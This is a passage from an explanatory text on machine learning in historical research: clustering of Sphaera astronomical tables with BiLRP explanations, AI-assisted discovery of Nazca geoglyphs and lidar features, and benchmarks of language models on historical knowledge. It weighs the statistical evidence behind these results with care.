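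An image network first picked out pages that probably contained tables, and people checked the results. A second network, with seven layers, then located the digits. The team trained it on 4,687 digits from a wide range of printers, and on patches of pages showing text, drawings and other material. For each digit from 0 to 9, the network produces a map of the page with high values where that digit appears. It identified 96 per cent of the test digits correctly.

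The next steps follow fixed rules and need no training. To find the pair 25, the program shifts the map for 5 slightly to the left, lays it over the map for 2 and keeps the smaller value at each point:

map of 25 = min(map of 2, shifted map of 5)

The result is high only where a 2 has a 5 immediately to its right. The program can therefore find 25 even if its training examples included only 12 and 51. It counts how often each of the 100 possible pairs occurs on the page, and how often each digit stands alone, which gives 110 numbers. Because it ignores where the pairs occur, it can match the same table in two different layouts.

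Finally, a method called k-means sorts the pages into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, here 1,500, and assigns each page to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its pages and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

Each of the 110 numbers has a plain meaning, unlike the entries in the coin model's learned representation, and a historian can check one of them by counting the 25s on a page. This part of the model is interpretable by design. Only the digit network is opaque, but people can compare its output with the printed page.

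The team tested the grouping on 71 pages from a table that gives the Sun's place in the zodiac for each day of the year. These pages are hard to tell apart because they contain only numbers up to 31. With the pair counts, the groups were 90 per cent pure, meaning that nine in ten pages belonged with the others in their group. Counts of single digits reached 78 per cent, and the learned representation from VGG-16, a general image network not adapted to tables, reached 64 per cent. These figures cover only one kind of table, so they do not give an error rate for the whole collection.

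### Dividing a similarity score with BiLRP

A heat map of one page, such as Grad-CAM produces, cannot show why a program found two pages similar, because a match depends on both. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP to divide a similarity score among pairs of features, one from each page. It applies to scores that multiply the matching entries of two lists, u and v, and add the results:

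y = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

BiLRP builds on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a single output back through a network. Each unit k divides its share of the output, rₖ, among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed:

rⱼ = Σₖ rₖ × aⱼwⱼₖ / (a₁w₁ₖ + a₂w₂ₖ + …)

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j, and wⱼₖ is the weight that connects it to unit k. The program repeats this step, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. It does so for every entry in both lists and then combines the results for each pair of patches, i on one page and i′ on the other:

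R(i, i′) = r₁(i) × r₁(i′) + r₂(i) × r₂(i′) + …

In this formula, r₁(i) is the part of the first entry that comes from patch i. If the network adds no constants in its calculations, the R values for all pairs of patches add up to the similarity score.

Suppose one short table contains the numbers 12, 25 and 30, and another contains 25, 12, 12 and 40. Treat each printed number as one patch. The counts for the pairs 12, 25, 30 and 40 are then (1, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 1), and the similarity is:

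y = 1×2 + 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 3

BiLRP divides this score as follows:

| | 25 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **25** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **30** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A historian can see which numbers produced the match. If the program had matched the ruled lines around the tables instead, the high values would be on the patches that contain the lines.

An explanation of a similarity score does not fully explain a cluster, because k-means works with the distance between two lists:

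distance² = u·u + v·v − 2(u·v) = 3 + 6 − 2×3 = 3

BiLRP divides up only the product u·v. In this example, the distance comes from the extra 12, the 30 and the 40, but BiLRP assigns zero to the 30 and the 40. A historian who wants to know why two pages ended up in different clusters would do better to compare their counts.

Some popular heat maps hardly depend on what a network has learned, so BiLRP needed testing. Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand and trained a network to reproduce it exactly. Since they knew the rule, they knew what a correct explanation should look like. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the correct one than those from a simpler method based on gradients.

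### What the checks revealed

The team looked beyond accuracy because the accuracy score measured only how well the digit network told one digit from another. When trained only on digits, the network identified about 95 per cent of them correctly, but almost 60 per cent of its activity on a sample of full pages fell outside the digits, on letters, drawings and other material. The letter O, for example, looks much like a zero. Adding patches without digits to the training data reduced the share of activity outside the digits to 9 per cent and left accuracy about the same.

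The team then used BiLRP to compare their model with VGG-16 on a pair of tables that both models rated as similar. BiLRP traced their own model's score to numbers that the tables shared, and VGG-16's score mostly to table borders and other geometric shapes. This difference matters for the historical claims because printers had their own type and layout habits. A model that matched borders might group pages by printing house, and a city with a few busy printers would then look uniform even if its tables contained different numbers.

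In the preprint, Eberle and colleagues conclude that they could verify their approach "from a single pair of tables". One pair can be enough to find a fault, as it was with VGG-16, but it cannot show that the model works on faded, crooked or crowded pages. The team could run BiLRP on a few hundred pairs chosen at random from the clusters and report how often a substantial part of the score came from something other than shared numbers.

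The comparison may also have put VGG-16 at a slight disadvantage. The preprint's calculations use the simplest setting of LRP, which makes BiLRP identical to the gradient method it had outperformed in 2020. Gradients get noisier as networks get deeper, and VGG-16 is much deeper than the digit network. But VGG-16's low purity score suggests that its poor match with the numbers was real.

In one case, an explanation revealed a difference between the two versions of the Sun tables. The version for the sixteenth century puts the Sun 21 degrees into Capricorn on 1 January, while the version for students of ancient literature puts it at 16 degrees. Both contain the same numbers, with one column shifted against the other, so their pair counts barely differ. The shift became visible when the team used BiLRP to highlight the matching 30s. A historian with both pages open could also have learned the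 difference from the title, which describes the ancient version as suited to the times of the old poets.

### How varied were each city's tables?

To measure variety, the team looked at how the table pages from each city were distributed over the 1,500 clusters. If pₖ is the share of a city's pages in cluster k, the entropy H is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is high when the pages are spread over many clusters. A city that printed more pages could fill more clusters, so the team subtracted log N, the highest entropy possible for N pages. A city with eight pages in eight different clusters scores 0, while one with eight pages in two clusters of four scores log 2 − log 8, or about −1.39, because its printers used each table four times.

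Frankfurt am Main and Wittenberg had the lowest scores of the 32 printing centres. The table below lists the main patterns with the team's proposed causes.

| Place or period | Pattern in the tables | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Very repetitive | 13 of 17 editions reprint just two earlier ones |
| Wittenberg | Very repetitive | Political control of teaching by the Reformers |
| Venice | Very varied | International printing trade serving many markets |
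| Geneva, Mainz and Saint Gervais | Similar to one another | Many editions of one commentary by Clavius |
| Early 1550s, all cities | Sudden fall in variety among dense tables | Five editions of a work by Finé |

Frankfurt and Wittenberg have similar scores, but the team explain them differently. For Frankfurt, they looked up the editions and found the reprints. For Wittenberg, they rely on other historical evidence. The Reformer Philipp Melanchthon helped design and supervise the university's curriculum, and he and Martin Luther worked closely with the town's printers. Melanchthon wrote a text urging students to take up astronomy, which printers issued in 1531 and at least 63 more times by 1619. The illustrations in Wittenberg's astronomy books also stayed the same for decades.

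This makes political control plausible, and Eberle and colleagues say only that it was "presumably" the cause. But the entropy score is no better evidence for control than for ordinary commercial reprinting, which produced the same result in Frankfurt. The team could test this by counting each work once per city and recalculating the scores. If Wittenberg still scored low, different authors there were using the same tables, and reprinting alone could not explain the uniformity.

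The evidence about Finé is stronger. Variety among the densest tables fell from 1551, and the fall disappeared when the team removed his five editions from the data. The fall also appeared with any number of clusters from 500 to 3,000, but not with 100. The team attribute the burst of editions to the rules of the book trade. A publisher could obtain a *privilegium*, an exclusive right to print a new work. This right often lasted only two years, so the publisher had a strong incentive to fill the market quickly. Publishers also held back part of a print run and sold it later with a new title page as a new edition.

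The project estimates that the collection represents about 350,000 copies, assuming that printers made about 1,000 of each edition. If some editions were leftover sheets with a new title page, fewer students owned these books than the estimate suggests.

### Did the authors copy one another?

The team also found a group of forty editions with many similar tables, printed in twelve cities between 1551 and 1622. Four scholars account for 36 of them: Clavius with twenty, Thomas Blebel of Wittenberg with eight, Finé with five, and the Italian astronomer Francesco Giuntini with three. Most of these men worked for powerful institutions, including the French crown, the Jesuit order and the leading Protestant university. Eberle and colleagues infer that these institutions watched and imitated each other, and that their rivalry helped bring more mathematics into astronomy teaching.

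BiLRP supports the claim that the similarity lies in the numbers, at least for the pair of pages the team examined, but it does not show that anyone copied. Two astronomers who used the same value of ε in the formula for the Sun's path would produce nearly the same table without seeing each other's work. Both might also have relied on the Alfonsine tables, a medieval collection that underlies many of the calculations in these books.

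Shared mistakes would be better evidence. If two books have the same wrong figure in the same place, one probably copied the other or both used the same source. A historian could use the clusters to choose which pages to compare, but could not find the mistakes from the pair counts, because one wrong digit changes only a few of the several hundred counts on a dense page, and the network misreads about 4 digits in 100.

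Proof that a printer copied a table would not show why he did so. He might have wanted to save the cost of a new calculation, follow a university's syllabus or profit from a famous name. Historians would have to look for evidence of his motive in contracts, letters and university statutes.

### Climate zones and the ancient Sun

The clusters also helped the team choose subjects for closer reading, including climate zones, which are bands defined by the length of the longest day. Ancient geographers divided the habitable world into seven of these zones, which reached only about as far north as Paris. Some later tables list nine zones, extending far enough to include Wittenberg, and others list about 24, running from the equator to the polar circle.

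| Zones | Tables in the collection | Cities that printed them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 117 | 19 |
| 9 | 26 | 7 |
| 24 | 81 | 22 |

The peak in 24-zone tables came mainly from books that also printed the older seven-zone tables, although one might expect the longer tables to have replaced the older ones as Europeans explored more of the globe. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the new scheme succeeded because it drew on the authority of the old one. An expert corrected the list of climate tables by hand, so this argument no longer depends on how the model found them.

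However, the choice of books partly determines the result. Every edition in the collection is related to Sacrobosco's textbook, which sets out the seven zones in its third chapter. An author who broke with Sacrobosco entirely and printed only the 24 zones would not be in the collection. The team suggest adding more advanced works, which would show whether the two schemes also appear together in those.

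Their conclusion about the Sun tables goes further beyond the evidence. Ancient writers often dated events by the Sun's place in the zodiac, and scholars in Wittenberg made the ancient version of the table so that students could convert those references into calendar dates. In the preprint, the team report that this version spread only in northern Germany. In the 2024 article, they argue that the knowledge needed for such dating became shared across Europe and probably strengthened science as part of a European identity. They base this wider claim on the general influence of Wittenberg's textbooks. Lecture notes or chronicles from Italy, France or Spain that used the Wittenberg method would support it much better than any similarity score.

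### Explanations designed around historians' questions

Members of the Sphaera project want explanation methods to become a regular part of historical research. They argue that an explanation should be faithful to the model and detailed enough for a specialist to interpret. They think the broad patches of a Grad-CAM map often lack that detail, so they prefer methods such as LRP that give each pixel a score.

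They tried this on the question of what counted as a mathematical instrument in the early modern period. Their first network separated pages that showed instruments from pages without pictures. It succeeded, but its heat maps didn't help the historians, because the network only had to detect whether a page had an illustration. The team then added machines and scientific diagrams as separate categories, so that the network had to find features that distinguished instruments from other pictures. The historical question therefore determined how they trained the network as well as how they displayed the result.

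Guided Backpropagation produced sharp but misleading maps, which shows that finer detail does not make an explanation more faithful. The project recommends testing the maps by deleting the highlighted pixels, but this test cannot reveal a problem with the labels. Modern historians decided which pictures showed instruments, so a faithful heat map shows how the network reproduces their definition. To learn how early modern people used the term "instrument", the historians would also need captions and texts in which authors of the period apply it to an object.

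Eberle and colleagues let historians inspect the digits and pairs in the tables before looking at the clusters. The researchers hope to extend the approach to other sources and eventually to build an assistant that proposes "genealogies" between sources before anyone reads them closely. Digits suit this approach because people agree on how to identify them, whereas a diagram or a paragraph has no equally obvious unit to count.

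A genealogy also has to show which edition derives from which. A similarity score cannot show this, because comparing Finé with Clavius gives the same number as comparing Clavius with Finé. Publication dates would put the editions in order, but two similar books may both derive from a third that has not survived. The assistant would have to look for mistakes that appear in one edition and recur in later ones, and for that it would need the positions of the digits, which the pair counts omit.

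## Finding sites and geoglyphs from the air: how detection shapes the sample

The Sphaera team had every page of its collection, so a historian who thought the model had missed a table could open the book and look. Archaeologists who search a desert or forest from the air have no complete record of sites to check the model against. They use the model to decide which places to visit, and those visits supply the evidence for what people built and where. If the model regularly misses one kind of site, that kind will look rare in later studies.

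The same thing happens without machine learning. In the south-west Amazon, enclosures with a bank but no ditch are hard to detect in satellite images. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* reports that researchers using lidar, which measures ground height with laser pulses, found them to be much more common than expected. Anyone who relied on the satellite images would have overestimated how often the builders dug ditches.

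### From labelled photographs to a field visit

The Nazca desert in southern Peru is famous for its geoglyphs, designs that people made about 2,000 years ago by clearing stones from the ground. Researchers took nearly a century to find 430 figurative ones, which depict animals, people or objects. In *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*, Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues (2024) report 303 more from six months of fieldwork.

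According to the technology site Xataka On, the earlier total consisted of 50 line-type figures (giant outlines) and 380 relief-type figures (smaller and much fainter). All the new ones are relief-type. The team designed the model to find only this type because they considered the distribution of the large figures to be known from earlier aerial studies, according to a passage that Gizmodo (2024) quotes.

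*Climatic & Anthropogenic Hazards to the Nasca World Heritage* (2024), an article on the same project, reports that archaeologists first marked geoglyphs in aerial photographs of part of the desert, then confirmed them on the ground. The confirmed figures became the training labels. The photographs have pixels 10 centimetres wide. Archaeology Magazine's *More Than 300 Geoglyphs Discovered in Peru* (2024) gives the width of the new figures as roughly 3 to 6 metres. At that size, they are 30 to 60 pixels wide in the photographs but only 5 to 10 in the project's satellite images.

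The team had a few hundred known geoglyphs to train on, whereas image networks usually need tens of thousands of pictures. They therefore started with a network already trained on other images and cut the known figures into fragments to get more examples. The trained network maps the probability that each location in the desert contains a geoglyph. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and a low one brings in fainter figures but also more gullies and tyre tracks.

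heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs* reports that the model suggested 47,410 locations. Archaeologists looked at the photographs of these and kept 1,309 as likely candidates, about one in 36. They then visited some of the candidates on foot and photographed them with drones.

### How many suggestions were right?

Two measures describe a detector's errors:

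precision = real sites among the suggestions / all suggestions

recall = real sites among the suggestions / all real sites in the area

Yamagata University's 2024 press release, *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*, says that 968 candidates still awaited a field survey, so the team had surveyed 341 of the 1,309. Xataka On reports that the model suggested only 178 of the 303 new figures. Dividing all 303 by 341 would therefore overstate the model's precision, at 89 per cent.

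| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Locations the model suggested | 47,410 |
| Candidates the archaeologists kept | 1,309 |
| Candidates surveyed in the field | 341 |
| New figures the model had suggested individually | 178 |
| Other new figures | 125 |

If each of the 178 figures corresponds to one candidate, precision after human screening was 178/341, or 52 per cent. Applying that rate to all 1,309 candidates gives a precision of about 1.4 per cent for the model's original list. The archaeologists who screened the photographs therefore did much of the detection. The 1.4 per cent estimate also assumes that they rejected no real figures, but nobody has checked the 46,101 rejected locations on the ground.

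The university credits the model with a 16-fold increase in the rate of discovery. Archaeology Magazine's *Nazca Ghost Glyphs* (2025) puts the rate from 2004 to 2020 at 18.7 figures a year, and 303 is 16 times that. Counting only the 178 figures that the model suggested, the increase is between nine- and tenfold. Neither comparison accounts for the hours worked. Smithsonian Magazine's *See Newly Discovered Nazca Drawings That Depict Llamas, Human Sacrifices and More* reports that the project took more than 2,600 hours of human inspection and fieldwork. Archaeologists might also have found more than 19 figures if they had spent that long on the photographs without a model.

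### Counting what nobody found

The blog post *AI-accelerated Nazca survey of Peru nearly doubles the number of known figurative* (2024) reproduces the caption of the team's map, which divides the new figures into three groups: those the model suggested individually, those belonging to a group of figures the model had detected, and those the team came across during the survey where the model had predicted nothing.

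The last group proves that the model misses some figures, but it can't be used to estimate how many, because the surveyors found these only when they were already in the area, mostly to visit candidates. The Jerusalem Post quotes Marcus Freitag, an IBM physicist who worked on the project, as saying that the model eliminated 98 per cent of the images. This makes such a large survey possible, but it also means that people never inspected most of the desert for this study.

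False alarms are easier to count than misses, because to estimate misses surveyors would have to search ground where they expect to find nothing. The team visited 341 candidates, and about 163 of them were not new figures. If the 341 were a random selection, the true precision would probably lie within about five percentage points of 52 per cent.

Suppose the model ruled out 400 square kilometres of desert that contain 500 undiscovered figures, or a little over one per square kilometre. A crew that walked ten of those square kilometres, chosen at random, would expect to find about 13. But the figures occur in groups, so the crew might find none or 40, and would then estimate zero or about 1,600 for the whole area. To get a useful estimate, it would need to walk much more ground, which would use up most of the time the model had saved.

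Ecologists estimate unseen animals by comparing two searches, and archaeologists could do the same with sites:

total sites ≈ (sites in search A × sites in search B) / sites in both

*Archaeological Sites Detection with a Human-AI Collaboration Workflow* (2023) provides a possible example from Maysan province in Iraq. Archaeologists had marked 20 probable sites on images of a 104-square-kilometre area. A model found 17 of these and suggested about 20 other shapes, most of which the researchers considered useless but easy to dismiss. Suppose all 20 of the archaeologists' sites were real, along with three of the model's extra shapes. The formula then gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 17, or about 23.5 sites. The two searches together found 23, so they would seem to have missed almost nothing.

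That conclusion would be too optimistic, because the formula works only if a site that one search misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Both searches in Maysan used images taken from above, so both could miss a settlement buried under river mud, and the estimate would not account for it. Since nobody had surveyed the province on the ground, the 17 matches measure agreement between a model and some archaeologists, not how many sites exist.

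### People, llamas and severed heads beside the trails

Sakai and colleagues used the larger collection to explain what the geoglyphs were for. They classify 81.6 per cent of the small, relief-type figures as human-related, meaning they show people, domesticated animals or severed heads. The large, line-type figures mainly show wild animals (64 per cent). The relief-type figures lie an average of 43 metres from winding trails, and the line-type figures an average of 34 metres from a network of straight lines and trapezoids. The team concludes that individuals or small groups made and viewed the small figures, while whole communities used the large ones in rituals. Yamagata University calls the small figures "billboards" that gave information to people on the trails.

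The detector could have produced part of this pattern. It was trained on known relief-type figures, and if most of those showed people and heads, it may find more of them and miss plants or unfamiliar shapes. The archaeologists who screened its suggestions may have had a similar bias, because two eyes in a round head are easy to recognise in a patch of stones.

Training on fragments should reduce the problem a little, since a short stretch of edge may occur in many motifs. The team's record of how it found each figure allows a better test. If human-related motifs are about as common among the figures the model missed as among those it suggested, the model probably did not favour them.

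A worst-case calculation limits how much the detector could have raised the share of human-related figures. If the 81.6 per cent covers all 683 known relief-type figures, about 557 are human-related. Removing the 178 figures that the model suggested, and assuming all of them were human-related, leaves 379 out of 505, or 75 per cent. Removing all 303 new figures on the same assumption leaves 254 out of 380, or 67 per cent. Human-related figures are therefore a majority even without the detector's suggestions. The detector also had no part in finding the line-type figures used for comparison.

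Undiscovered figures could lower the share further. The university believes that the desert has more than 1,000 relief-type figures. If there were exactly 1,000, and the 317 not yet found all showed other subjects, human-related ones would make up 56 per cent. With 1,200, the share would fall to 46 per cent. The university's projection relies partly on the detector. At the 52 per cent rate, the 968 remaining candidates would yield about 500 more figures, and the Miami Herald reports that the team expects several hundred of the candidates to be authentic. But if the surveyors visited the most promising candidates first, a smaller proportion of the rest will be authentic.

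The figures' average distance from the nearest trail, 43 metres, should be compared with the distance expected by chance. If the trails ran parallel to one another, a distance d apart, a random point would lie an average of d/4 from the nearest one. Randomly placed figures would therefore average 43 metres from a trail if the trails were 172 metres apart. If the trails were a kilometre apart, the expected average would be 250 metres, and 43 would be strong evidence that people deliberately placed the figures near trails.

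*Geoglyphs and formative-period activity in the middle Chillón Valley, Peru* applies this kind of test to geoglyphs elsewhere in the country. It compares their distances from likely routes with those expected under explicit models of random placement, and repeats the comparison under different assumptions about where people could have put them. A similar test at Nazca would also have to allow for where the surveyors walked. If they followed the ancient trails between candidates, they would have been more likely to notice extra figures beside a trail than far from one.

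### The tar kilns that were not tar kilns

The fieldwork at Nazca mainly confirmed or ruled out suggested figures, whereas in Louisiana it changed what archaeologists thought they had found. Financial Express describes a study, published in *Advances in Archaeological Practice* in April 2026, that trained models on simulated structures placed in real lidar data from the Kisatchie National Forest.

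The researchers had noticed 12 circular structures near Camp Livingston, a Second World War military base. They looked like tar kilns, in which workers slowly burned pine under a layer of earth to extract tar. Historical accounts mention tar-making in Louisiana, but archaeologists had never documented a kiln there. Kilns further east have a raised centre surrounded by a ditch, whereas the Camp Livingston structures had a sunken centre inside a raised bank, with a small pit beside it.

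Twelve examples are too few to train a network, so the researchers wrote a program to make more. It chose random points in a lidar map of the ground, avoiding steep slopes and streams, where tar kilns do not occur. Around each point, it drew a circle, roughened the edge to imitate erosion, raised a bank, lowered the interior and added a pit. Because the program placed the structures, it could label them automatically. A second set had rings without pits. For a third, the researchers took real kilns from South Carolina and inverted the terrain, so raised centres became hollows. Each set contained 379 structures.

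They trained a network on each set and ran it on four square kilometres that included the original 12. Many of the first predictions were natural mounds, which are round but domed. A simple program removed these by checking whether the ground curved up or down, a rule that any archaeologist can follow. It also removed very small objects and anything within 15 metres of a stream.

| Training set | Predictions left after filtering | Original 12 found | New possible sites |
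|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rings with pits | 142 | 9 | 6 |
| Simulated plain rings | 709 | 12 | 11 |
| Real kilns in inverted terrain | 376 | 11 | 7 |

The more exact simulation produced far fewer false alarms but missed three of the 12 structures. The plain rings found all 12 but also flagged hundreds of ponds, stream beds and indistinct shapes. The researchers argue that low precision is acceptable when people can quickly reject bad predictions on a screen, although this moves work from the field to the office. The recall figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated structures were based on the same 12 used for the test.

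The team visited 11 of the original structures and two of the new ones, and bored into the soil at two of the original ones. A tar kiln should leave charcoal, charred pine, a wooden pipe or a hard clay floor. The team found none of these, only recent fill on undisturbed natural clay about 30 centimetres down. They concluded that soldiers had probably dug the structures during training. Based on a 1944 manual, the structures may have been howitzer emplacements, but the researchers want more historical evidence before accepting this.

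The detection was still sound, because the model had picked out real structures of the shape it was trained to find. The 9 out of 12 stays the same whether tar-makers or soldiers dug them, and only the name given to the shape was wrong. A heat map could not have exposed the mistake, because the lidar data recorded only the surface and the evidence against the kiln theory was in the soil. It might well have made the theory look better by highlighting the bank and the pit, which the researchers had deliberately put into the simulations.

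The mistaken theory may also have limited the search. The program placed no simulated structures near streams because tar kilns do not occur there, and the 12 known structures fit that rule. The filter then dropped every prediction near a stream because many false alarms were bends in stream beds. Soldiers chose gun positions for different reasons than tar makers chose kiln sites. Anyone now mapping the training area should add simulated structures near streams and check the predictions there by eye.

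The team could not visit some structures because of thick undergrowth, so it judged them from images and their closeness to the base. It would not have recognised a real kiln among them.

### Roman forts and the problem of irregular sites

Nautilus' *How AI Is Helping Archaeologists Make Discoveries* reports that Jesse Casana, an archaeologist at Dartmouth College, had found about 400 Roman forts by eye in aerial images of the Middle East and expected to find thousands more. Students who helped him missed real forts and marked things that weren't forts, so he had to redo their work. He had published two articles on how disappointing automatic detection was, and for most of his career he recommended looking at everything. He now thinks he may have been wrong and hopes to train a model "almost as good as me".

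That hope makes Casana's own judgement the standard. If he marks the test images, a model that finds a fort he overlooked will be scored as wrong. He could measure his consistency by searching some of the images again after a few months, without seeing his first marks. A second specialist could search them too. Without knowing how often Casana agrees with himself and with another specialist, no one can tell whether a model that agrees with him 90 per cent of the time is worse than he is or simply differs from him on doubtful cases.

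Forts are also a favourable case because their form is regular. Emily Hammer, an archaeologist at the University of Pennsylvania, says models learn most easily from regular sites, but most archaeological sites are irregular. In Afghanistan, she has mapped caravanserais, which were roadside inns for traders on the Silk Road. They tend to have a monumental entrance and a courtyard surrounded by rooms, and to stand alone beside a road. She and Casana plan to train a model on them and use it to search Soviet maps of a much larger area.

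Such a search could add many buildings to the map of Central Asian trade, but most would be inns with a standard plan. Traders may also have slept in villages or in smaller inns with no fixed plan, which the model would tend to miss. A historian who compared the number of detected inns along two routes could then wrongly conclude that one route had more traffic, when more of its inns simply followed the standard plan.

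### What a visit can test, and when nobody can make one

An explanation of a model can only cover the image or terrain data the model received, while a site visit provides new evidence. Someone standing at a suspected geoglyph can see whether people moved the stones, and a soil sample can show whether anyone burned pine there. Excavation can reveal when people built a fort, how long they used it and what stood there before. Pottery from the Nazca trails could help show whether people were walking them when others made the figures. None of these methods would directly show what travellers thought the figures meant.

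Surveys on foot can also find sites that no model flagged, provided the surveyors don't search only the flagged locations. *Multiscale anthropogenic feature detection in the Argentinian Andes* (Peters, Jambajantsan and colleagues, 2026) combines satellite detection with drones and survey on foot.

Fieldwork is often impossible or unwelcome. Casana says that many communities do not want the sites disturbed, and that some are on private land, which is usually closed to archaeologists. Excavation is slow and expensive, and it destroys what it uncovers, so a team cannot repeat it after a mistake. The finds then need storage and care indefinitely. Casana would be content never to dig again and prefers to record sites from above.

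When archaeologists can visit only some of the candidate sites, their choice of which to visit affects the sample a second time. If they go to the candidates nearest a road, the confirmed sites will cluster near roads. They could avoid this by choosing at least some of the locations at random, including some that the model rated as unlikely.

Farming, irrigation and the growth of cities have destroyed many sites that still appear in declassified spy photographs from the mid-twentieth century. If a model identifies a fort in one of these photographs where a town now stands, archaeologists cannot visit the site to check. They can look for the fort in other old photographs and maps, or test the model on forts that survive. But surviving forts are mostly in places that farmers and builders left alone, so the model's accuracy on them may not hold for the fertile land where the losses were greatest.

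## Asking language models about the past

Most of the models described so far do a single job, such as restoring inscriptions or matching tables. Anyone can also ask a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, a historical question and get several fluent paragraphs. The answer may include causes, dates and references, but a reader cannot tell from the text which sources influenced it or how much each one did.

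### From training text to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, then adjust it using examples of good answers and ratings from people or other models.

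Suppose the collection contains 100 statements about the age of a town wall. Ninety give 1200 BC, all copied from one old encyclopaedia, and ten give 1000 BC, from excavation reports. If p is the probability that the model assigns to 1200 BC, the first stage of training tries to minimise:

average loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9. If the program always picks the most probable token, every user will read that the wall dates from 1200 BC. A historian would count the ninety copies as one source and would probably prefer the excavators, but this loss does not depend on whether the statements are independent. Later training can correct the answer only if someone who knows about the wall rates the answer.

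Readers are even less likely to notice what an answer leaves out. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that four models answered questions about African development without mentioning Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment, or the work of Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon and Achille Mbembe. The answers did use the word "postcolonial". A student who had not read these authors would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

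### Generated and retrieved citations

A model can produce a reference like any other text, by adding one probable token after another. The result may be a real book or a plausible title attributed to a scholar who never wrote it. In *The leading AI models are now good historians*, the historian Benjamin Breen recalls that ChatGPT used to invent sources or recommend terrible ones when he asked for further reading. He found that GPT-4o suggested relevant books he had not considered, though he thought scholars still had to read them.

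Many systems now search the web or a library before answering and add the documents they find to the model's input. A retrieved citation at least leads to a document that exists. The reader still has to check whether the document contains the claim and gives good grounds for it. The model may also have produced the claim from its training and attached a document on the same subject. A historian could test this by changing a date in the model's copy of the document and asking again. If the answer keeps the old date, the date did not come from that document.

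Willison (2025) defends Breen by drawing a related distinction between relying on what a model has retained from training and giving it documents to work from. Critics had assumed that Breen was doing the former, but Breen gave the model original documents in the case studies. A historian who supplies a document can compare the model's answer with it line by line.

### Thirty-six thousand questions from the Seshat databank

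Seshat is a databank that records features of past societies, such as writing, law courts and types of weapon. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) turned about 36,000 of its entries into multiple-choice questions. Each question names a society and a period and asks whether a feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The last two answers apply when direct evidence is sparse and scholars rely on indirect evidence, so the questions test knowledge of the state of the evidence as well as the facts.

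"Present" is the right answer to 47 per cent of the questions, so a program that always chose it would look fairly good. To prevent this, the team used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the four answers:

balanced accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

The program that always chose "present" would then score 25 per cent, the same as random guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did best of the seven models, with 46.0 per cent, although it had scored 95.8 per cent on a test of high-school world history. Even when the models did not have to distinguish direct from indirect evidence and chose only between "present" and "absent", the best score was GPT-4o's 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

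| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

The low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa fit the common worry that training texts contain too little about these regions, but this would not explain Europe's middling score. The questions may be harder for regions with plentiful sources, where scholars can record subtler features. Comparing scores on the same feature in the same centuries across regions would help to separate the two effects.

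GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3 per cent on questions about 8000–6000 BC and 38.7 per cent on questions about the years after AD 1500. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early periods well and struggle with the complexity of later ones. However, a model can answer many early questions from a general rule, such as that nobody had writing in 7000 BC. Guessing may also earn a higher score in early periods. For 10,000–8000 BC, two of the models scored exactly 33.3 per cent, which is what a program would get by always giving the same answer if only three of the four possible answers were ever correct.

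The team concludes that the models fall short of experts, but no experts took the test, and a specialist on Rome might do poorly on questions about the Chuuk Islands. The answer key also contains judgements that other historians could dispute. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries, and graduate research assistants had coded the other 22,000 under supervision. The team expects review to change fewer than 5 per cent of entries.

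These scores are now out of date. Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Hauser works, reported that the team hoped to test newer models such as o3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an entry in a database of tests, still lists seven models, and the top-ranked ones date from 2024. Llama-3.1-70B is first with 53.2 per cent and GPT-4-Turbo second with 53.0, apparently measured as the simple percentage of correct answers. On that measure, both score only about six points higher than always answering "present" would.

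### Later tests of historical knowledge and reasoning

Other researchers have tested newer models, but with different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable with the Seshat results. *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists of general facts drawn from Wikipedia, not specifically historical ones. Models of every family and size tested did worse on Africa and Asia than on Europe and the Americas. Because 78 per cent of the questions concern North America, the overall score hardly reflects performance on Africa and Asia.

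*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used questions drawn from the Chinese imperial examinations to test 18 models on their use of evidence as well as recall. Even the best model struggled with complex research questions.

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* describes HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for reading images, translating and searching archives. HistAgent answered 28.5 per cent of a set of difficult questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 18.6 per cent for GPT-4o with ordinary web search. With two attempts it reached 36.5 per cent, but a historian who did not know the answer would have to decide which attempt to believe.

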